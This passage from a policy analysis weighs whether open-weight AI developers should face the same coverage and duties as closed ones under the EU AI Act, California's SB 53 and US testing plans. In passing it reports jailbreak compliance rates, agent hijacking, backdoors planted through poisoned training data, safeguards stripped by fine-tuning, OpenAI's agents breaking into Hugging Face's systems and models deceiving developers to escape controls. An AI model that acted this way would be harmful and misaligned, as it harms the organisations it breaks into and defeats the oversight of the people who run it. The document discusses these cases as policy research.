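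Newer models may fall between the two thresholds. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip peaked at 989 trillion operations a second and ran at 50% utilisation, the cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days and the states' threshold of 10^26 in about 117, so a two-month training run would fall between them. This only illustrates the scale, because Moonshot may have faster chips and probably doesn't use all of them for one model.

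Revenue matters only for developers above the compute threshold. Unlike the free-model laboratory in the earlier example, Meta and Alibaba earn far more than $500 million a year, so either would have the full duties if it published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The state laws are less clear than the EU's rules about whether they cover companies that modify someone else's model. SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Read literally, this could make a start-up a frontier developer if it spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, reads New York's law as excluding companies that only build on others' models. A rule like the EU's one-third test would resolve the ambiguity.

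The size conditions in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and Anthropic's framework do not mention model licences either. Openness matters more under the three bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, a developer would need a licence from the regulator to release an advanced model. If publishing weights counts as a release, the regulator could stop an open model only before its weights were published, but could suspend a hosted model later. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not show how the bills would treat published weights, so the sponsors should make this explicit.

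### The White House's voluntary tests

The US government reportedly took the opposite approach and exempted open-weight models from its own tests. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the programme would examine cybersecurity risks in the leading models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but would not apply to open models.

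Their report relies on three anonymous sources. The Straits Times carried a similar Bloomberg report, also based on unnamed sources, that officials had announced the decision at a closed meeting with AI companies on 4 August. The two accounts support each other, though they may share some sources. The White House had not published the framework at the time and might keep it private. If it does, outsiders may not be able to tell whether officials later changed or dropped the exemption.

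The reports differ on how much an exemption would leave out. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe open models as less advanced than the best American ones, which would make them a lower priority for testing. According to Bloomberg, Chinese developers had recently released a wave of open models that rivalled the top American models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shaken investors' confidence in the American lead.

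The exemption means that the government would not routinely test open-source developers' models before release, when a warning would be most useful. It does not relieve those developers of any duty, because participation is voluntary for everyone. The government could still download and test a model after publication, but by then anyone else could have downloaded it too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants compulsory reviews for both open and closed models, which would also apply to his company's open-weight competitors. Others in the industry object to restrictions on open models, among them Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run such models.

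Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. But some officials had considered restrictions on open-weight models, so the exemption did not reflect a settled view across the government.

### Software stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, puts the organisations behind open-source software in a separate category with a few duties of their own, rather than exempting them from some of the duties that companies have.

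An "open-source software steward" is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use and helps keep it viable. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after Log4j, fits this description well. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it helps develop the software. The authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

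Companies that sell products containing the software have much heavier duties. If a company finds a vulnerability in an open-source component, it must tell the component's maintainer, and if it writes a fix, it must share the code. This addresses the problem that Meyers and colleagues identified in the AI Act, where a company that discovers a serious fault in a model may have no duty to tell the model's developer. The law requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from December 2027.

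A similar category would suit the non-profit laboratory whose model 4,000 hospitals use. The laboratory would need a way for hospitals to report faults and a policy for correcting them, both of which affect patients' safety more directly than a summary of its training data. The category depends on what an organisation does for the software, so the laboratory would be covered even if it had no revenue or trained only a small model.

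The steward category would not have covered XZ Utils, because its maintainer was an individual volunteer and only a legal person can be a steward. Stewards also cannot be fined, so the category would be too weak for a company like Alibaba. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids that problem by treating a company as a manufacturer if it makes money from its open-source software. An AI version would need the same distinction, and its drafters would have to decide whether a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service is a steward or a manufacturer.

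### The first information requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw its model. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

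The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the office and 29 August was a Saturday. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said only that the Commission had used its powers for the first time "this week".

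One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. It covered the missing summary and how the companies comply with copyright law.

The second set matters more for open-source developers because the exemption covers neither of these duties. A company that published its model's weights under a fully open licence would still have to answer a request for information. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring such a request, according to Mondaq.

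The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen said that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not identify the Chinese companies, and none is known to have replied publicly. An exempt Chinese company may have no representative in the EU, so the office might have to deal directly with its headquarters. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe would be harder still, although the Commission could pressure hosts and customers there.

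Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says that no Chinese model developer signed the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, while about 190 other organisations did. That code is voluntary and covers a different part of the AI Act, so signing it does not show whether a developer complies with the rules on general-purpose models. The commentary suggests that steps Chinese developers take to satisfy the EU might conflict with Chinese limits on exporting advanced models.

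Huxiu also claims that developers of advanced Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters have all the systemic-risk duties, whether or not the models are open. The Act contains no such test. Training a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A Chinese developer that relied on the commentary might take on duties it doesn't have or stay out of Europe unnecessarily.

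DeepSeek has since adopted rules of its own. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company published a policy on 3 December that requires one approval to offer a model on its servers and another to publish the weights. DeepSeek will assess the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, with stricter requirements as a model approaches the most advanced systems in any of these areas. Before publishing weights, it plans to test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, since people who download the model won't have them. Exame does not connect the policy to the AI Office's requests, and DeepSeek can change it at any time.

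## The argument for equal scrutiny, premise by premise

The claim that open-source developers should face the same scrutiny as commercial providers can mean that the same coverage threshold should apply to both, so that publishing a model's weights doesn't affect whether the law covers its developer. It can also mean that both should have the same duties once the law covers them.

Suppose two companies train equally capable models and have the same number of users, but one runs its model on its own servers and the other publishes the weights. Equal coverage means a law binds both companies or neither. Identical duties would mean both must, for instance, cut off a customer who uses the model to plan an attack. The first company can do that in minutes by closing the customer's account, but the second has no account to close. A legislature could cover the second company but give it a different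 duty, as the EU did with software stewards.

The argument for equal coverage has four premises:

1. A developer's duties should depend on how its model affects the public, not on the model's price or licence.
2. Open models can affect the public as much as closed ones.
3. Publishing a model does not replace scrutiny of it.
4. An exemption for open models would move development and demand towards them.

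The first three premises are sound enough to support equal coverage. The fourth is weaker because it depends on how burdensome the duties are. None of the four supports imposing identical duties.

### Price and licence

Atkinson defends the first premise at length, drawing many of his examples from copyright, privacy and contract law. Meta released a model that had memorised a Harry Potter book, and he thinks each download of the model probably distributed the book. Meta cannot recall the copies, but he argues that "difficulty is not an affirmative defense for breaking the law". Atkinson now teaches at the University of Texas and has no obvious commercial stake in the question.

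His argument works best for laws that already bind everyone, such as copyright law, where a developer that wants an exemption has to justify it. A law on frontier AI creates new duties, so the legislature has to justify those first. The usual justification is harm to people who had no say in how the developer built the model. If a model leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, the patient is in the same danger whether the hospital paid for the model or downloaded it for free.

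However, the law often ties duties to commercial activity, and with good reason. Product liability rules generally bind businesses, not a neighbour who gives away homemade jam, and the AI Act applies to a general-purpose model only if someone supplies it commercially. A business has income to pay for compliance and can pass the cost on to its customers, while a volunteer who faces the same paperwork may quit.

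But these laws use commercial activity partly as a stand-in for scale. A free model can reach millions of people, while the neighbour's jam reaches a few households. A company such as Alibaba also has the staff and money to test a model before giving it away. A drug company, for comparison, must run clinical trials even if it gives its drug away.

The non-profit laboratory with a model in use at 4,000 hospitals is a harder case, because its effects are large and its budget is small. The small budget is a good reason for the government to pay for testing, but not for leaving the model untested. The first premise therefore holds for deciding which developers the law should cover, though a developer's income still matters to how much the law can require of it.

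Atkinson would still exempt some research. To qualify, an institution would have to meet four conditions:

- it is a non-profit organisation;
- its main purpose is scientific research, not product development;
- it releases everything for non-commercial use, under licences that require modified versions to carry the same terms;
- it gives access only to verified researchers.

Other groups could ask a democratic body for an exemption if they could show that they needed one.

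Atkinson's exemption is almost the reverse of the EU's, which requires a licence that lets anyone use the model, including businesses. No model could qualify for both. Atkinson's fits the first premise better, because restricting a model to researchers limits how many people a flaw can harm, while an open licence does not. But a model that only verified researchers can get is not open-source, or even open-weight, in the usual sense. The hospitals' laboratory would not qualify, and neither would Ai2, Atkinson's former employer, for models that anyone can download.

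Atkinson accepts that his position could make open-source development "prohibitively expensive and complex". That would be a serious problem if it affected every project. A law on systemically important developers can avoid most of this problem by setting its threshold high enough to exclude ordinary research projects, whatever their licence.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The second premise needs little further support when the harm comes from wide use or dependence, because a model does not have to be advanced for many people to use it or for hospitals to build it into their systems. The dispute is mostly about misuse, such as cyberattacks, where the danger depends on what the model can do.

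Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on an index that combines results from many tests. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, just under the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old.

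The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives another estimate, based on a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly.

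| Test | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's cyber tests | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | recent models in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | 2026 | about 7 months |

Open models fell slightly further behind on Epoch's index but caught up on AISI's cyber tests, so together these results don't show that the overall gap is closing.

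Epoch's four-month estimate is also generous to open models. Epoch counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. If the open model's estimated score must be higher, the average lag is six months. The true gap may be larger still, because closed developers do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often use open models through outside hosts, which may run them less well than their developers would and so make the gap look larger than it is.

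The answer depends heavily on the skill, as a newer model shows. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out after Epoch's study ended. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did far worse than the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, though better than GLM-5.2. The model also helped develop attacks without refusing.

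An open model can be dangerous even if it trails closed models by several months. Suppose a closed model can break into a common type of hospital server, and five months later an open model can do the same. The open model is just as dangerous as the closed one was, unless hospitals have patched their servers in the meantime. The lag matters mainly because it gives defenders time, and AISI warns that they now have less of it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

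A compute threshold can treat every licence alike and still miss capable open models. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148.2 for capability and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference within the margin of error, but took about 11 times as much compute by an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. By these estimates, GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and Kimi K2.5 is below it, even though they are about equally capable. GPT-4, from 2023, is also above the threshold, with a score of only about 126. This is another reason to give a regulator a second way to cover capable open models.

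### Marginal risk

The most serious objection to the second premise is that comparable ability does not mean comparable harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. Suppose 1,000 people try to write a certain kind of malicious software each year, and 200 succeed with the tools they have. If the release of a new open model raises that number to 230, the model's marginal risk is the 30 additional successes.

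Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most of the studies did not clearly measure how much open models added to the risk. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but they are right to ask how much risk these models add. A study that shows a model giving dangerous advice is weak evidence of added risk if the same advice is easy to find with a web search.

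They found that the research available in early 2024 could not establish how high the risk was, not that the risk was low. They called for more research, and tests before release would supply some of it. One of their examples of low marginal risk, the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, is also out of date, because the models that AISI and CAISI now test can do far more than those of 2024.

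The choice of baseline can also hide a growing problem. If ten companies, one after another, each publish a model that adds 30 successful attempts a year, the yearly total rises from 200 to 500. Each company can truthfully say that its own model added little risk beyond that of the models already available. A regulator that measures marginal risk should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed starting point.

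Even a perfect measure of marginal risk would not justify exempting only open models, because a closed model also adds little risk if its rivals already offer the same abilities. A legislature that exempts developers for low marginal risk should let both open and closed developers argue for an exemption. Kapoor and colleagues also define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so it does not cover a defect that accidentally corrupts records in thousands of hospitals.

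### Release cannot be reversed

Unlike a closed release, an open release cannot be undone if the risk assessment turns out to be wrong, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Besides the lost safeguards and missed corrections described earlier, they warn that users with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune the model to add dangerous abilities, and that attackers have a reason not to install corrections.

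A model that behaved safely in the developer's tests may therefore behave unsafely once other people have it. Seger and colleagues want the risk assessment before release to cover what people could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves in the developer's tests.

The irreversibility of release does not refute the argument about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues also say that release is irreversible, so the disagreement is about how much harm a developer would be unable to undo. An irreversible release is dangerous only if the model can cause harm. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing models had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks arise. They expected some later models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and recommended government oversight "when stakes are sufficiently high".

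Developers of closed models do not fully control them either. Some let customers fine-tune their models, which can also weaken safeguards, and thieves can steal weights. But a developer that still runs the model can at least suspend an account or withdraw a feature.

If a second developer publishes an equally capable model four months after the first, the first release gives attackers only four months' extra access. The law can prevent both releases only if it binds both developers.

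An open model cannot be recalled once it is released, so it is more important to find its dangers beforehand, while the developer can still decide not to publish it. A legislature that accepts this might cover both open and closed developers but require more testing of open models.

A model's licence alone is a poor guide to how well it resists misuse. CAISI's 2025 evaluation, as described by the Manhattan Institute, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also much easier to hijack. But OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted hijacking at least as well as any of DeepSeek's. A rule that treated all open models as safe, or all as dangerous, would misclassify either DeepSeek's models or gpt-oss.

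### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Supporters of open release say that it provides its own scrutiny. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the most prominent recent statement of this view. Signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Microsoft has since said that more than 270 companies and organisations have signed.

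The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also think defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they reject a ban as the answer.

Many signatories would gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and many smaller signatories build products on cheap models. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its main products are closed, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported two days before the letter that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles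 down on open-weight risk stance* adds that OpenAI reportedly kept lobbying against open weights after it signed.

There is good evidence for part of what they say. A 2023 index of developers' transparency found that major open developers tended to disclose more than closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues explain that some safety research requires the weights, and that researchers sometimes need a model without the filters that closed developers add. Hugging Face ran into such filters in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. When its staff asked leading closed models for help analysing the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute.

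Dario Amodei disputes the more general claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In a post published by Anthropic in July 2026, he argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The Hugging Face incident does not settle this, because defending a computer network is very different from developing and distributing a vaccine. Amodei wants each model tested before release to answer such questions.

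Weights also leave out much of what a regulator needs to know. Kapoor and colleagues, who generally favour openness, say that weights do not guarantee transparency about a model's data sources or the harm it causes in use. Weights do not reveal the developer's internal test results. If a developer found that its model sometimes invented drug doses and released it anyway, outsiders would have to rediscover the problem themselves.

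Information about incidents is also hard to collect because it is spread across many users. Suppose the non-profit laboratory's model makes the same mistake twice a year in each of 4,000 hospitals. Together the hospitals see 8,000 mistakes a year, but each may dismiss its own two as bad luck. The pattern becomes visible only when someone combines their reports, which nobody can do by studying the weights.

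Outsiders' tests can also miss a hidden back door, as in the earlier experiment with a rare trigger word. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data planted a back door in a language model. It adds that nobody has publicly shown a state-planted back door in a Chinese model. That is weak reassurance, since tests can miss them.

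Outside researchers also can't inspect the weights until the developer has published them, when it is too late to stop the release. They are likely to concentrate on famous models, so a small model that only hospitals use may get little attention.

The third premise therefore holds. Publishing a model gives outsiders better access than most closed developers offer, and a law could count it towards any duty to let researchers examine the model. But publication does not replace tests before release, disclosure about training, or a way to collect reports of harm.

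### Whether an exemption moves development and demand

An exemption could affect the prices customers pay and the compliance costs developers bear. The evidence is clear that customers will move to open models. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of weekly traffic. The institute attributes their success largely to low prices, which result from many hosts competing to run the same weights. These figures show that demand can shift quickly, but not that legal exemptions caused the shift.

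Light duties on closed developers would probably lead few customers to change supplier. Nagle and Yue found in a 2025 study that closed models on OpenRouter cost about six times as much per token as open ones. If compliance raised closed developers' prices by 2%, that ratio would rise only from 6 to 6.12.

Delaying releases could matter much more than requiring documents. Suppose a government review delayed every new closed model by three months while open developers could publish at once. If open models trail by four months, the review would cut the closed developers' lead to one month. A company planning a new model would then have a strong reason to publish the weights to avoid the wait. So the fourth premise is plausible for laws that let a regulator delay or block a release, but weak for laws that mainly require documents.

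There is less evidence about developers' motives. Atkinson lists the AI Act among the legal advantages that can make open source attractive, but no one has measured how many companies chose open source for that reason. Until someone does, the fourth premise can support the case for equal coverage but cannot establish it on its own.

### Incumbents

Equal rules may protect large closed developers from competition. David Sacks, an investor who advises the Trump administration, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture". According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he believes Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source rivals. Axios also notes that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models.

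Amodei denies this motive. He says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposes barring American companies from using Chinese open models. He says such a ban would shield Anthropic from competition but do little to stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He does want compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic would still gain if testing slowed down its cheaper rivals. But its own models would face the same tests, and his proposal leaves undecided whether open models will turn out to be more dangerous.

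The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree less about testing than their public dispute suggests. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" on open models, but they support rigorous evaluation and attempts to break models' safeguards. They do not ask for open models to be exempt from tests that closed ones must pass. They disagree with Amodei mainly about timing. They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", while he wants to look for dangers before release. Nobody can withdraw an open model's weights after release, so waiting for demonstrated harm is least suited to the models the signatories defend.

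Exempting less capable models answers much of the objection about incumbents, but a small laboratory that trains a very capable model would still be covered. It would find testing harder to afford than Anthropic would, which is a further reason for public funding.

Equal coverage is also easier to defend if the tester is not accountable to either open or closed developers. NDTV Profit reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. If the largest closed developers had most of that influence, they could set the tests for the open developers that undercut their prices.

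### Foreign models

A national law cannot easily bind a foreign developer, whose model weights can cross the border in minutes. If the United States tested only American models, Chinese models would go untested even if open and closed American developers were treated equally. Customers might then prefer the Chinese models, as they would under any other exemption, according to the fourth premise.

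Start-ups fear the opposite policy of keeping foreign models out. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* describes a separate letter from July 2026, in which the Little Tech Association, a group of more than 200 start-ups, argued that restricting access to foreign models would weaken American start-ups and leave the AI giants with a monopoly. The start-ups have an interest in cheap models, but they are probably right that a ban would raise their costs. Requiring foreign models to pass the same tests as domestic ones would be less drastic, although it would have the same effect as a ban if the foreign developers refused to take part.

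Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China is also at risk. In the meantime, he wants stricter controls on chip sales to China, which would make it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law. Those controls would hurt Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* notes that the United States already restricts sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and blocks sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

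The White House has reportedly left open models out of its voluntary tests, which NDTV Profit calls a setback for Amodei. The outlet quotes Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying that a "regulatory regime" would be obsolete within 48 hours. If he is right, that is also a reason not to impose rules on closed models.

Leading American developers want Congress to let them cooperate on security without breaking competition law, partly so that they can stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. In return for this protection, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed independent risk evaluations. It hopes that better American models would draw users away from Chinese ones. The institute has no model to sell, but it campaigns for wider competition in AI and wants American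 technology to dominate.

The plan is attractive because it offers customers an alternative to foreign models without banning any, and because it puts evaluation before release, when it matters most for an open model. The institute admits that its aims are in tension. The models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone who wants to copy the developers' best work. The institute believes such models exist but calls the range narrow.

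The plan would leave a large gap in coverage because it would bind only companies that want the legal protection. DeepSeek would have no reason to join. Neither would the hospitals' laboratory, which has no rivals to cooperate with and no secrets to protect from distillation. The plan could therefore supplement a law that covers open developers but not replace one.

The foreign models objection shows that equal coverage in one country cannot fully achieve its purpose, but exempting domestic open models would only add more untested models to the foreign ones. A government also has some influence over foreign models through the hosts and businesses that offer them within its borders, but none over people who download the weights at home.

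## Which duties an open-source developer can perform

An open-source developer can perform any duty that concerns its own work, such as testing a model before release, but not one that requires control over other people's copies. Several common duties involve both, and a legislature can often make them feasible by limiting them to what the developer knows.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, takes much the same position. He does not want open projects to be exempt from regulation, but says that obligations should "reflect an actor's actual knowledge and control". He thinks too many bills assume that a single company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens to it afterwards.

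The table applies this test to ten duties for a developer that publishes its weights and runs no service of its own. A developer that also sells access to its model can perform all ten for the customers of that service.

| Stage | Duty | Possible? | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | publish a safety framework | yes | it should say which test results would stop publication |
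| Before | test the model | yes | tests should include modified versions |
| Before | undergo an outside audit | yes | the audit covers the developer's work, not other people's use |
| Before | protect whistleblowers | yes | nothing |
| Before | protect the weights | yes | the duty ends at publication |
| At release | publish risks, known faults and a contact address | yes | this may be the only message that users ever get |
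| After | report incidents | partly | the developer knows only what people tell it |
| After | monitor use | no | the model runs on other people's computers |
| After | correct faults | partly | the developer can publish a correction but not install it |
| After | withdraw the model | no | the developer can stop offering it, but copies remain |

### Duties before release

California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. Most of them, such as internal governance and the use of outside assessors, apply in the same way whether or not the developer publishes its weights. The main exception is risk reduction, because an open developer can only build safeguards into the weights or decide not to publish the weights.

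SB 53 also requires the framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model. An open developer can use this part of the framework to commit to a point at which it can stop a release, for example by requiring a separate approval before it publishes weights, as DeepSeek's policy does. The act also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but an open developer's improvements to its framework mostly protect users of its later models.

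Under the act, giving a model to someone mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can give outside testers the complete weights before it has to publish anything.

Audits are also compatible with open release. SB 1047 included outside audits, but SB 53 left them out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. The laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore check whether the hospitals' laboratory ran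 the tests it claims, and whether anyone reads the reports that hospitals send. The auditor could not check how 4,000 hospitals use the model, but the same is true of many products that companies audit today.

Whistleblower protection concerns the relationship between a developer and its staff, so publishing a model's weights doesn't affect the developer's ability to provide it. It may do little for volunteer-run projects, because SB 53 protects certain employees, and a volunteer expelled for raising a safety problem is not an employee.

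The duty to protect weights has to end at publication, as it does in SB 53, but security still matters before then. A thief who stole the weights a month early would have the model before the developer finished testing it, and perhaps before the developer decided it was too dangerous to publish.

Open developers could also comply with a newer proposal. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. At that stage the model is still on computers the developer controls, even if the developer plans to release the weights later.

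### How long safeguards last

Testing an open model is harder than testing a closed one because users can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some researchers have designed safeguards meant to survive retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined several of these in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes to the test conditions could make a safeguard that had looked durable fail. A developer's claim that its safeguards are permanent therefore deserves little trust until outsiders have tried to break them.

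Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model appears to be a more durable safeguard than teaching the model to refuse. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models withstood over ten times as much retraining on that material as models with earlier safeguards, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They were fairly small, at about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest open models. Filtering is less promising for cyberattacks, because a model that can find and repair security flaws already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

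A developer can also test how dangerous its model becomes once someone removes the safeguards. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that these versions still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. This is the right kind of test for an open release, although OpenAI was judging its own product and people may later find ways to get more out of the same weights.

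None of this research supports a legal duty to keep safeguards in place after release. A law can reasonably require the developer to test how well the safeguards survive modification, publish the result, and treat the model as unprotected if they do not survive.

### Reports, warnings and corrections

An open-weight developer can learn about faults from users without monitoring them, as a carmaker learns about faulty brakes from drivers and garages. SB 53 already requires every frontier developer to publish a way to contact it when it releases a model. After receiving a report, the developer can reproduce the fault on its own copy of the weights, post a warning on the model's download page and publish a corrected model under a new version number.

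A carmaker can usually trace the owners of its cars through public registers, but nobody keeps a register of the people who have copied an open-source model. The developer can invite users to sign up for safety notices, but it cannot make them sign up, read the notices or install the correction. Removing the old version from its own page stops new downloads there but not from other sites. A licence could require users to install safety corrections, but the developer would still have to find out who had ignored the requirement and take them to court.

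Reporting deadlines work well enough if they start when the developer learns of an incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that never learns of an incident can't miss the deadline. This is fair to a developer that cannot see how people use its model, but it also rewards one that leaves reports unread. The law should therefore require developers to publish an address for reports, and to read and answer the ones they receive.

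SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident only partly fits open models. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or unauthorised modification, that leads to death or injury. This category loses most of its meaning once the developer has authorised everyone to download and change the weights. Another is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, which can happen only while the developer is running the model. The remaining two, catastrophic harm and a loss of control that kills or injures someone, can occur with a copy running on anyone's computer.

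People who are not developers can also report these incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. For an open model, the first report will often come from a host or a user, so the office can decline to review reports from the people most likely to know about an incident. Requiring it to review reports from hosts and from organisations that use a model in critical services would fix this without obliging it to investigate every complaint about a chatbot.

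### Passing duties to hosts, modifiers and deployers

Most of the abilities a developer loses at release pass to someone else. The table shows who can do what once the weights are public.

| Organisation | What it can find out | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | faults that people report | warn users and publish corrected weights |
| Host | requests to its own servers | suspend a customer, replace or remove a model |
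| Modifier | effects of its own changes, complaints from its customers | repeat its changes on the corrected weights and test the result |
| Deployer | what happens to patients, borrowers or other people affected | stop using the model, check past decisions, report the fault |

Suppose the hospitals' laboratory has published its model, and a software firm has fine-tuned it to draft letters for patients going home. A cloud company hosts the firm's version for 300 hospitals, and another 100 run it on their own machines. The original model sometimes drops a decimal point, so that a dose of 0.5 mg becomes 5 mg, and the firm's version has inherited this fault.

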